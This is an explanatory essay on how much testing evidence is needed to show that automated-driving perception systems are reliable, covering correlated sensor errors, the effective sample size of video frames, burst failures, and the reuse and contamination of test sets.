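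Berk and colleagues calculate how much of this benefit remains when the errors are dependent. In their example, each of three identical sensors makes one safety-relevant error in 10⁷ hours and takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds. With independent errors, the majority would be wrong 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times an hour. A correlation of only 0.00001 raises this to about 3 × 10⁻¹², roughly seven million times as high. The effect is so large because, when one sensor errs, the correlation raises the probability that another errs in the same cycle from about 1.4 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000.

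They also calculate how much driving it would take to show that the whole system makes at most one error in 10⁷ hours. If the sensors err independently, each needs to err at most once in 20 hours, which 40 hours of driving without an error are enough to show. If they always err together, it takes 19.2 million hours, the same as for a single sensor. At a correlation of 0.0001, it takes 5,900 hours. But a team that has driven for 40 hours without an error has no errors from which to estimate the correlation, so it cannot tell which figure applies.

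Carmakers rely on this kind of argument. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In one simplified example, camera, LiDAR and radar miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Estimating each sensor's failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k failures in n trials gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, their majority vote fails with a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. A team testing the whole system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

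This factor of 100 shrinks quickly if the sensors' failures are correlated, as a check with the beta-binomial distribution shows (the check is not in the paper). If each of the three sensors has a failure probability of 0.002, the vote fails 1.2 times in 100,000 when failures are independent, 7 times at a correlation of 0.01 and 54 times at a correlation of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, about 1,900 successful stops by the whole system would support the same estimate, so the factor falls to about 2.

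Werling and colleagues call independence the assumption of a "first analysis". To support it, they propose training the three networks on separate datasets. Where they can identify a common cause of failure, they split the data by that cause. If each sensor fails on 0.1% of encounters in dry weather and 2% in rain, and one encounter in ten is in rain, the average failure rate is 0.29%. Putting that average into the voting formula gives 2.5 failures in 100,000 encounters, but applying the formula to dry and wet encounters separately and weighting the results gives 12. Splitting the data works only for causes that somebody has identified. For other causes, they acknowledge that the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. The pedestrian example had only three misses in total.

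Some faults also bypass the vote. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among the software faults that corrupt sensor data before the system combines the data.

### How correlated are errors in practice?

In an early study, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered this to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Penalizing shared errors during training brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Giving each network a different view of a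 three-dimensional digit worked better, with a correlation of about 0.25. These were toy problems, and the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) also found shared errors on real driving data. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, they ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. The camera detector missed 53.6% of them and the LiDAR detector 39.8%. If these misses were independent, 21.3% of the objects would be missed by both detectors, but the actual share was 31.2%. The paper gives no correlation between the misses, but these shares imply one of about 0.40.

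Distance explains part of this dependence, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.16. So splitting the data by an obvious common cause reduces the dependence without removing it. Many of the missed objects would not matter to the car, and Cao and colleagues note that the figures depend on the pair of detectors. The rare failures that a safety case is about may be more or less correlated than these common ones, so I would not assume independence for them without evidence.

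No vote can recover an object that every detector misses. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) use this to derive an upper limit on the reliability of any voting rule, equal to one minus the average share of errors common to all versions. For real objects in the nuScenes comparison, ignoring phantom detections, the limit would be 68.8%. A network that fuses camera and LiDAR data before deciding might do better, because weak signals from both can add up to a detection. But such a network has no separate channels to test, and Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that it has to be tested directly.

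Could a team first prove that the correlation is low and then claim the saving? Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For two networks that each fail with probability p, and a system that fails only if both do, the failure probability is approximately

$$p_{\text{system}}\approx\rho p+p^2.$$

If two networks each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million demands if their failures are independent, and about twice as often if the failures have a correlation of 0.001. To tell these cases apart, the team has to observe joint failures, which takes millions of demands. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separately written programs. A second sensor can still be worth having, since the camera detector found about a fifth of the objects that the LiDAR detector missed. To measure that benefit, Cao and colleagues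 had to run both detectors on the same objects and count the joint misses.

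## How much evidence do thousands of consecutive frames carry?

The zero-failure bound assumes independent tests, but neighbouring frames from a camera are nearly copies of each other. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If every frame counted as an independent test, 50 minutes of driving without a failure would be enough to show a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, and one car could reach 10⁻⁷ in five weeks of non-stop driving.

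### Why neighbouring frames fail together

Patel and Jung point out that consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position. They also share the road and the weather. A parked van that hides half of a stop sign in one frame probably hides it in the next.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a more general description. A program's inputs trace a path through the space of possible inputs. Inputs that cause failures tend to cluster in regions, so a path that enters such a region usually stays there for a while.

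Berk and colleagues distinguish causes of error that last a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, a low sun or an object that reflects little light, from those that last minutes or hours, such as the general weather. They treat the short ones as the main source of runs of errors, and the long ones as changing the error rate itself.

### The effective sample size

The standard way to discount correlated data starts from the scatter of an average. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the errors on n successive frames, each with variance σ², and let ρ_ℓ be the autocorrelation at lag ℓ, meaning the correlation between the errors on two frames that are ℓ frames apart. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of frames, divided by n². There are 2(n − ℓ) ordered pairs at lag ℓ, so

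$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{\ell=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{n}\right)\rho_\ell\right].$$

For independent frames, the bracket is 1. In a recording much longer than the time over which errors stay correlated, the factors (1 − ℓ/n) are close to 1 wherever they matter. The effective sample size is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{\ell\ge 1}\rho_\ell},$$

which *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026) describes as the number of independent samples that would give the average the same variance.

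The sum is easy to work out if the correlation shrinks by a constant factor φ with each frame, so that the autocorrelations are φ, φ², φ³ and so on. They add up to φ/(1 − φ), and the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}.$$

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this form to compare learning from weakly and strongly correlated sequences at the same effective sample size. Matching 2,000 independent samples takes 3,000 data points at φ = 0.2 and 18,000 at φ = 0.8.

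Consecutive video frames are more strongly correlated than that. Suppose φ = 0.99 at 10 frames a second, so the correlation halves about every seven seconds. The 36,000 frames of one hour then carry as much information as 36,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 180, independent frames, one for every 20 seconds of driving. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of the frames, a team that treats all 36,000 as independent will report a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, when the correct margin is 4.4 points.

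A faster camera does not add evidence. At 20 frames a second, the hour has 72,000 frames, but the correlation between neighbouring frames rises to √0.99, or about 0.995, so the effective sample size is still 180.

Many datasets consist of short separate recordings rather than one long one. If each recording has m frames and any two frames of the same recording have correlation ρ, each frame has m − 1 correlated companions and

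$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and use it when they interview several people from the same household or village. The validation set of nuScenes has 6,019 labelled frames in 150 scenes of about 20 seconds and 40 frames each. These frames are equivalent to about 290 independent frames if we assume ρ = 0.5, or about 1,200 if we assume ρ = 0.1. More frames per scene would add almost nothing at ρ = 0.5, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenes divided by ρ, which is 300.

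### Why formulas for averages mislead about rare failures

These formulas describe how precisely a team can measure an average, which mostly reflects ordinary errors. Failures can follow a quite different pattern. Suppose a detector makes harmless errors on 10% of frames, scattered at random, and also fails on one frame in 10,000, in bursts that last 20 frames on average. A team that computes the autocorrelation of all errors together will find almost none, because the harmless errors far outnumber the failures, and the formula will give an effective sample size of 97% of the frames. But a test for the failures needs 20 times as many frames as it would if they occurred singly.

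The autocorrelation of the failures alone cannot be estimated from a test without failures, because an autocorrelation is a covariance divided by a variance, and both are zero in such a test. A team that wants to use the zero-failure bound therefore has no data from which to correct it for autocorrelation.

Salako and Zhao point out that a longer run without failures increasingly supports two explanations. Either the program has no faults, or its outcomes are so strongly correlated that one success guarantees the next. Under perfect correlation, a component with a 1% failure probability fails on either every frame of a recording or none. It therefore has a 99% chance of getting through a million-frame recording without failure, and those frames provide only as much evidence as a single test. Testing on more frames of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations.

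Even when there is something to measure, estimates of the effective sample size are rough. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026), which applies the effective sample size to computer network measurements, ignores negative autocorrelations because they are often noise in short sequences. It then shrinks the result further as a precaution, and states that this correction is a heuristic, not a confidence bound.

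### Counting bursts instead of frames

A bound for failures that come in bursts requires a model of the bursts. Salako and Zhao use one that Klotz proposed in 1973. Their analysis is Bayesian, but the model is also useful without one. In this model, a fraction p of all frames are failures, and the frame after a failure also fails with probability λ. A burst then lasts L = 1/(1 − λ) frames on average, so λ = 0.95 gives L = 20.

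Over a long recording, bursts start as often as they end. A burst ends after a share p(1 − λ) = p/L of all frames, so after a correct frame a new burst starts with probability

$$a=\frac{p/L}{1-p}\approx\frac{p}{L}.$$

A run of n frames is free of failures if the first frame is correct and no burst starts after it, which has probability

$$(1-p)(1-a)^{n-1}\approx e^{-np/L}.$$

For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so np/L must be about 3, and the team needs

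$$n\approx\frac{3L}{p}$$

frames without a failure. This is the rule of three with bursts in place of frames. For p = 10⁻⁴ the requirement grows as follows:

| Mean burst length L | Frames without a failure | Driving at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 30,000 | 50 minutes |
| 5 frames | 150,000 | 4 hours |
| 20 frames | 600,000 | 17 hours |
| 200 frames | 6 million | 7 days |

Even with the right correlation, the effective sample size would overstate the number of frames needed here. The autocorrelation of the failures is about λ^ℓ, so with λ = 0.95 the first-order formula divides the number of frames by 1.95/0.05 = 39 rather than by 20. The test would then require 1.2 million frames, about twice as many as necessary. Bursts vary in length, which makes the number of failed frames vary widely. This variation matters when estimating an average, but whether a test is free of failures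 depends only on whether any burst starts.

Statisticians who study floods and market crashes call 1/L the extremal index. According to *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019), Leadbetter showed in 1983 that extreme values occur in clusters whose mean size is the reciprocal of this index, and Hsing showed in 1987 that separate clusters are independent in the limit. Hsing's result supports treating bursts as independent events, provided that conditions far apart in the recording are unrelated.

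General correlation between frames is a poor guide to whether failures come in bursts. *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows* (2024) notes that the index is always 1 for independent data, but that an index of 1 does not imply independence, so frames can resemble each other closely while the rare failures among them still come one at a time.

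A team that has seen some failures can estimate L. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) defines clusters by cutting a series into blocks of equal length. Dividing the number of failed frames by the number of blocks with at least one failure gives the mean burst length. Picking failed frames at random and averaging the lengths of the bursts around them would overestimate L, because longer bursts contain more frames and are more likely to be picked. Janßen and Segers (2022) warn against confusing the two averages in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes*. If half of all bursts last 1 frame and half last 39, the mean is 20, but a randomly chosen failed frame belongs to a burst of 38 frames on average.

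Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count events in this way. They test a monitor that predicts whether the path planned by a driving system will come too close to another road user. Depending on the planner, this happens in 7.4% to 8.1% of the nuScenes validation frames, or more than 400 frames. But one dangerous situation usually spans several frames, and joining consecutive ones leaves 67 to 115 episodes, each roughly four to seven frames long. They apply the same rule to false alarms, and conclude that the validation set, with 50 minutes of driving, is too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm per hour. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one per hour would take three hours of driving without a false alarm.

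Setting the target in bursts per hour removes L from the calculation, and it often fits the hazard better, since a two-second blackout is one danger rather than 20. A team that has a target per frame and has seen no failures must estimate L from other evidence. Earlier versions of the detector may have failed often enough to show how long its failures last. If a sign is in view for six seconds, a fault tied to that sign lasts at most 60 frames, but this limit doesn't apply to faults caused by fog.

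### What happened when Patel and Jung changed the unit

Patel and Jung's LiDAR study shows how much this choice can affect the result, because they analysed the same data once with frames as the independent units and once with whole recordings. Their detector combines four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. It reports a car when at least three of the four detect it, and attaches a measure of uncertainty to each detection. One version of the measure rises when the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and the other rises when their confidence scores for the presence of a car are low. The system discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Among the remaining detections, the average share of false ones per frame must stay below a limit. Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, plus two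 looser limits of 5% and 10% to see at what limit the method would start to give results.

They chose each threshold with Learn then Test, which keeps the share of false detections within the limit with 95% confidence if the units are independent draws from the same conditions. Then they applied the threshold, unchanged, to other conditions: from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, from one dataset and its detector to the other, and the reverse of each. In the new condition they computed a 95% confidence interval for the share of false detections. The threshold passed if the whole interval lay below the limit and failed if it lay above, and the result was undecided if the interval contained the limit. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the data.

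When each frame counted as a unit, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, either a pass or a fail. Only 5 were decisive when each recording counted as one unit, represented by its average over frames. All five were passes at the loosest limit, 10%, and came from nuScenes.

The zero-failure bound explains most of the collapse. At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 units, all without a false detection. Testing it takes 368 more, because the test uses a two-sided interval that splits the 5% error allowance equally between its ends. Seven or eight nuScenes scenes supply 299 units if each frame counts as one, but if each recording counts as one, the whole validation set supplies only 150 and KITTI only 45. Only 24 scenes show rain in daylight. At the rate rain occurs in nuScenes, a team would have to record more than 4,000 scenes to collect the 667 rainy ones needed to choose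 and test a threshold. Patel and Jung suggest recording a rare condition more often than it occurs, which distorts the average over all conditions but supplies the units for a test of that condition.

The results for far objects and rain are still useful, although they are counted in frames. At the 10% limit, thresholds from near objects failed on far objects and thresholds from clear weather failed in rain, on at least four of the five divisions, for one or both measures of uncertainty. Thresholds passed every time in the opposite directions, from far to near and from rain to clear weather. The next table shows what changed. Its last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen false detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, a common score for such measures.

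| Threshold moved | False share of all detections | Score of the uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |

The measure itself got worse at long distances. In rain its score did not fall, but the average share of false detections that passed the threshold rose from 9% to 17%, which a team watching only the score would have missed.

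At the stricter 1% limit, no threshold failed after a change of weather. Thresholds failed on one of five divisions when moving from near to far objects on KITTI, and on three of five when moving from far to near on nuScenes. The passes are not reassuring, because those thresholds kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame in which the system accepts nothing counts as free of false detections, so a detector can meet the target by reporting hardly any cars. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target for missed objects.

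None of the failures holds up when recordings, rather than frames, are treated as the units. The 17% estimate for rain is still the best available for these detectors, but it comes from at most 24 scenes. Those scenes also differ from the clear-weather ones in location and traffic, so a few unusual streets could account for the estimate.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Correlated frames cause a different kind of error when a team divides its data at random. If 80% of each recording's frames go into training and 20% into the test set, a test frame has at least one immediate neighbour in the training data with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The network has in effect already seen the test image, so its score reflects memory of that scene and is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Engineers call this leakage. Patel and Jung cite ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety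 of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which lists a frame in the training data and its near-copy in the test data as a lack of independence.

The remedy is to put each recording entirely on one side of the split. Xiong and colleagues do this because their monitor reads internal signals that carry traces of the particular sequence, so it may do worse on sequences it has never seen. They also keep together all simulated scenarios built from the same scene.

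To separate the effect of leakage from that of the choice of unit, Patel and Jung did an additional run in which they divided the data by recording but still counted frames. Every transfer that had failed on at least four of five divisions did so again, so leakage alone does not explain those failures. Most of the difference between 168 and 5 decisive outcomes presumably comes from the unit. They also found a possible trace of leakage in thresholds tested in the same condition for which they were chosen, which should rarely fail. On nuScenes, these thresholds failed in 0 of 112 cases when the frames were divided at random and in 5 of 113 when recordings were kept whole. Both rates are within the allowed 7.5%, but Patel and Jung call the 0 of 112 weak evidence because frames from the same recording were on both sides of the division.

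Splitting by recording removes near-copies of test frames from the training data, but some leaks remain because two recordings may show the same junction an hour apart. The test set also still contains near-copies within itself, so its frame count still needs a discount.

### Resampling scenes and thinning frames

A team can get realistic error margins for a measured score by resampling whole scenes. Xiong and colleagues draw 150 scenes at random from their 150 validation scenes, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all frames of each scene drawn, compute the score, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. The method works however strongly the frames within a scene are correlated, because it always includes or excludes them together.

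The width of the intervals depends far more on the number of scenes than on the number of frames. Xiong and colleagues also tested their better monitor in simulation, with 28,025 samples from 2,439 runs. The runs used only 14 scenes, and the interval for the monitor's main score was 12 percentage points wide. For the same planner on the real recordings, which had about 6,000 frames but 150 scenes, the interval was 8 points wide.

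Resampling scenes cannot show how high the failure rate might be if none of the scenes contains a failure. No resampled set will contain one either, so the interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero.

Thinning means keeping only every k-th frame. In the example with φ = 0.99, keeping one frame in 100 leaves 360 of the 36,000. These carry as much information about an average as about 167 independent frames, compared with 180 for the full hour, so thinning loses very little of that information and cuts the labelling by 99%.

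When bursts are rare, thinning saves labels but requires more driving. With p = 10⁻⁴ and bursts of 20 frames, frames 100 apart almost never fall into the same burst, so the team can treat them as independent and needs to label only 30,000 of them instead of 600,000. But collecting 30,000 frames at that spacing takes 83 hours of driving instead of 17, because most bursts fall between the labelled frames. Thinning makes sense when the labels it saves cost more than the extra driving.

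### When drives share a car, a day or a city

Separate recordings can also be correlated. Patel and Jung warn that nuScenes scenes come from longer continuous logs, so several scenes share the same vehicle, day and weather, and the effective number of units can be lower than the number of scenes. The cluster formula applies to recordings too. If a team makes 50 drives on each of 30 days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 drives provide about as much evidence as 250 independent ones.

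*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that process both images and text can warn of danger while a robot moves among people. Its 34,912 labelled frames come from only 25 recordings, and it compares the models recording by recording. Even if a model had no failures in all 25, this would show with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 11% of such recordings. Fifteen of the recordings come from just five indoor environments, three from each, so the number of independent samples may be lower than 25.

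The right unit depends on what causes the failures. A branch in front of a sign causes a miss on every approach to that sign, so a commuter who passes it 200 times has tested only one sign. Snow affects all signs on the same day. Dirt on the lens affects one car until somebody cleans it. A team has to choose units large enough to contain the effects of each cause it considers plausible, and must do so before it has seen any failures.

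### Is counting recordings too strict?

Counting by recording is too strict in one respect. The minimum of 299 units holds for any distribution of results, including one in which each recording is either entirely wrong or entirely right. This is equivalent to assuming that the burst length L equals the full length of the recording. With 40 frames per scene, a claim of p < 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 clean scenes, or 1.2 million frames. If bursts last 20 frames on average, half of that is enough. Patel and Jung acknowledge that their count by recording discards the variation within each one, and they plan to estimate the dependence between frames to find the effective number of units.

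Berk and colleagues give a reason to be less strict. If failures are rare and time intervals are long, the numbers of bursts in two separate intervals are approximately independent, even within the same drive. An hour-long recording with five stop signs would then count as five approaches rather than one. This seems reasonable for causes of failure that last only seconds, but it fails for a dirty lens, which can affect all five approaches.

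The number of recordings also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long to make each one. If nuScenes scenes were 10 seconds long instead of 20, the same validation images would make up 300 scenes, just above the minimum of 299.

For the stop-sign detector, the natural unit is the approach, since each approach is one demand. Suppose a team has driven 3,000 approaches in 600 drives on 40 days, with equal numbers of approaches in each drive and on each day, and has seen no failures. If approaches are independent, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The bound rises to 0.5% if only drives are independent, and to 7.2% if only days are. Patel and Jung would treat the recording as the unit until somebody has shown that the frames within it are independent. That default is sensible but not always cautious. If the detector's main weakness is snow, the team has at most 40 tests,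 and fewer if the snow fell in a single week.

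## When does a test set stop being independent evidence?

Even fully independent approaches are good evidence about a detector only if the team chose that detector without using them. The zero-failure bound limits the chance that a single detector, fixed before the test, passes by luck. If a team tests a hundred detectors and keeps the best one, a lucky pass is far more likely.

### Picking the best of several candidates

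Suppose 100 candidate detectors each fail on exactly 1% of approaches, and their failures are unrelated. Each has a 4.95% chance of getting through 299 approaches without a failure, so about five will. The chance that at least one passes is 99.4%, and a team that presents a passing detector with "95% confidence" is wrong.

To correct for this, the team can use the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With k candidates, the chance that any candidate with a failure probability of p or more passes n tests is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this below δ requires

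$$n\ge\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, showing that a component's failure probability is below p takes 3.0/p failure-free tests if it was the only candidate, and 7.6/p if it was chosen from 100 candidates using the same test set. For p = 0.01, that means 757 tests instead of 299. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only 2.3/p tests. This correction for multiple candidates is stricter than necessary when they are near-copies that tend to pass or fail together. A team can avoid the correction by choosing the winner on tuning data and testing only the winner.

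### When results guide the next attempt

The correction assumes that the team fixed its list of candidates before testing any of them, but developers usually look at the failures and then try to fix them. Suppose a detector fails on 30 of 3,000 test approaches. The engineers add those 30 to the training data, and the retrained network memorizes them but behaves as before on everything else. It now passes all 3,000 tests. The zero-failure bound would put its failure probability below 0.1%, but the true probability is still about 1%. A larger test set would not have helped, because the engineers would have had more failures to add. Real retraining probably also improves the network on other approaches, but a rerun on the same data cannot show by how much.

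Test results can mislead a team even if no test example enters the training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The training and test sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them by majority vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set, because the vote combined many chance correlations that were each very small.

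Statisticians call test-set reuse adaptive when each choice depends on earlier results. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the gap between measured and true error after k adaptive choices can be of order √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples, compared with √((log k)/n) for k choices fixed in advance.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, explain the difference with a tree. Suppose a team tests T detectors in turn and learns only whether each one passed. The first detector is fixed. The second is one of two, depending on the first result, the third is one of four, and so on, which makes 2ᵀ − 1 possible detectors in total. A bound that covers all of them also covers the ones the team actually builds. Putting 2ᵀ − 1 in place of k gives the last column of this table, for 95% confidence:

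| Detectors tested | Fixed list | Adaptive, pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/p | 3.0/p |
| 10 | 5.3/p | 9.9/p |
| 100 | 7.6/p | 72/p |
| 1,000 | 9.9/p | 696/p |

A team that stops at the first pass needs only the number required for a fixed list, because every earlier answer was "fail" and so only one path through the tree was possible. If the team stops at the second pass, 100 tests allow 5,050 possible detectors and the requirement is 11.5/p.

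Reusing one test set adaptively takes fairly few tests for a short series of updates. One reused set needs 9.9/p tests, whereas ten fresh sets with the same overall protection would need 53/p in total. Feng and colleagues reduce the number further by transferring a detector's share of the permitted error to later tests once it passes, and by accounting for the similarity between versions. These results hold only if the engineers never see which images failed, which is what they would most like to know. A practical compromise is to keep one set for finding faults and a second, sealed set used only to report whether a detector passes or fails.

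### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a program, Thresholdout, that gives more informative answers about a test set, which they call a holdout. The team can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through the program, which works as follows:

1. The team asks for an average, such as a detector's failure rate.
2. The program computes this rate on both the training data and the holdout. It compares the difference with a threshold, for example 0.04, plus some random noise.
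3. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training rate, so the team learns only that the two are close.
4. If the difference is above it, the program returns the holdout rate with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise ensures that no single holdout example has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. The team therefore learns too little about individual examples to fit a model to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

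Thresholdout is poorly suited to rare failures. If a network never fails on its training data and fails on 1% of the holdout, the difference is well below the threshold of 0.04, so Thresholdout will usually report a failure rate of zero. The holdout it needs grows with 1/τ², where τ is the tolerance. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 0.001, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof requires about 14 billion examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, but 1/τ² alone is a million at this tolerance. By comparison, testing a fixed list of 100 detectors against a target of 0.001 takes about 7,600 failure-free tests.

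### Learn then Test

Often the team has finished training and only has to set a threshold. Suppose the stop-sign detector issues a warning whenever its confidence is below the threshold. A high threshold means many warnings and few unflagged misses. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that uses the same data to choose the threshold and to guarantee the resulting failure rate.

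The team first lists the candidate thresholds and sets the highest acceptable failure probability α and the permitted chance of error δ. For each threshold, it then tests the hypothesis that the failure probability is above α, using labelled data that played no part in training. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few failures if the failure probability were exactly α, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. Finally, the team applies a rule that limits the chance of accepting any unsafe threshold to δ.

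The simplest such rule is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts a threshold if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed sequence testing instead starts with the threshold that should be safest, compares each p-value with the full δ, and stops at the first one that is too large. Here is an invented example with 1,000 approaches, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Warn below a confidence of | Failures | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.01) | Fixed sequence (limit 0.05) |
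|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.00004 | accept | accept |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.003 | accept | accept |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.029 | reject | accept |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.22 | reject | stop |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.79 | reject | not tested |

With fixed sequence testing, the team can set the threshold to 0.7 and claim with 95% confidence that the detector fails on at most 1% of approaches. The team doesn't need to correct for having tried several thresholds, because the procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ. The guarantee covers all accepted thresholds at once, so the team can pick the one with the fewest warnings.

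The method assumes that the approaches are independent draws from one distribution, and its guarantee applies only to that distribution. It makes no assumptions about how the network works. The team must fix the thresholds and their order before looking at the results. If the team dislikes the results and retrains the network, it needs new test data or a correction for reusing the old data.

The method returns no threshold if none passes. This happened to Patel and Jung when they limited the average share of false detections to 0.1%, even when they counted every frame as independent. Their largest selection sets had about 2,850 frames, fewer than the 2,995 error-free frames this limit requires. They also warn that a safety argument relying on several such results has to divide δ among them.

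### How much does reuse hurt in practice?

Researchers have reused public test sets heavily, with less overfitting than the worst case suggests. Hundreds of published results rest on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, accuracy fell, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Newer models lost the least accuracy, although they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set. This suggests that differences between the old and new images caused most of the drop. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with final rankings on unused data in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

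*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes reduced overfitting from test set reuse to similarity between models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) attributes it to having multiple classes, which offers little reassurance about a detector that only answers "sign" or "no sign".

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 randomly chosen configurations and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average test score of every architecture, by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on one set of photographs and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases the gain was smaller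 than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was chosen on the test set, the rankings barely changed. But the configurations were random, and Fregonara and colleagues expect that adaptive searches, in which each result guides the next attempt, could overfit more.

Stable rankings are also little help to a safety team, which needs to know the failure rate itself. If 30 detectors each fail on 0.1% of approaches, with unrelated failures, and all are tested on the same 3,000 approaches, there is a 78% chance that at least one will show no failures. That detector's score would be only 0.1 percentage points too high, which hardly matters on a leaderboard, but the safety team would see none of the failures it needs to measure.

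The effects may also be mild because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best score, which reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has many criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed for k submissions grows with log k, but once the number of criteria is of order log k, it can grow with √k. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials when the feedback included scores by task, and in 49% when it showed only new overall records. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development, but a team that studies its detector's results by weather, distance and time of day gets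 this richer kind of feedback.

The damage is much greater when test examples enter the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a language model on data that included six benchmarks, which raised its average score on them by 10.8 points over a model trained on a similar amount of clean data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public language models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in a programming benchmark together with their reference solutions. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four, but counting every leaked item as wrong lowered it to 68.6, the lowest. This adjustment is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items anyway.

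Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out. A carmaker that starts from a network somebody else trained may not know whether the network's training data included public driving recordings, so private recordings make a safer test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and treating each one as a validation set after it has been used.

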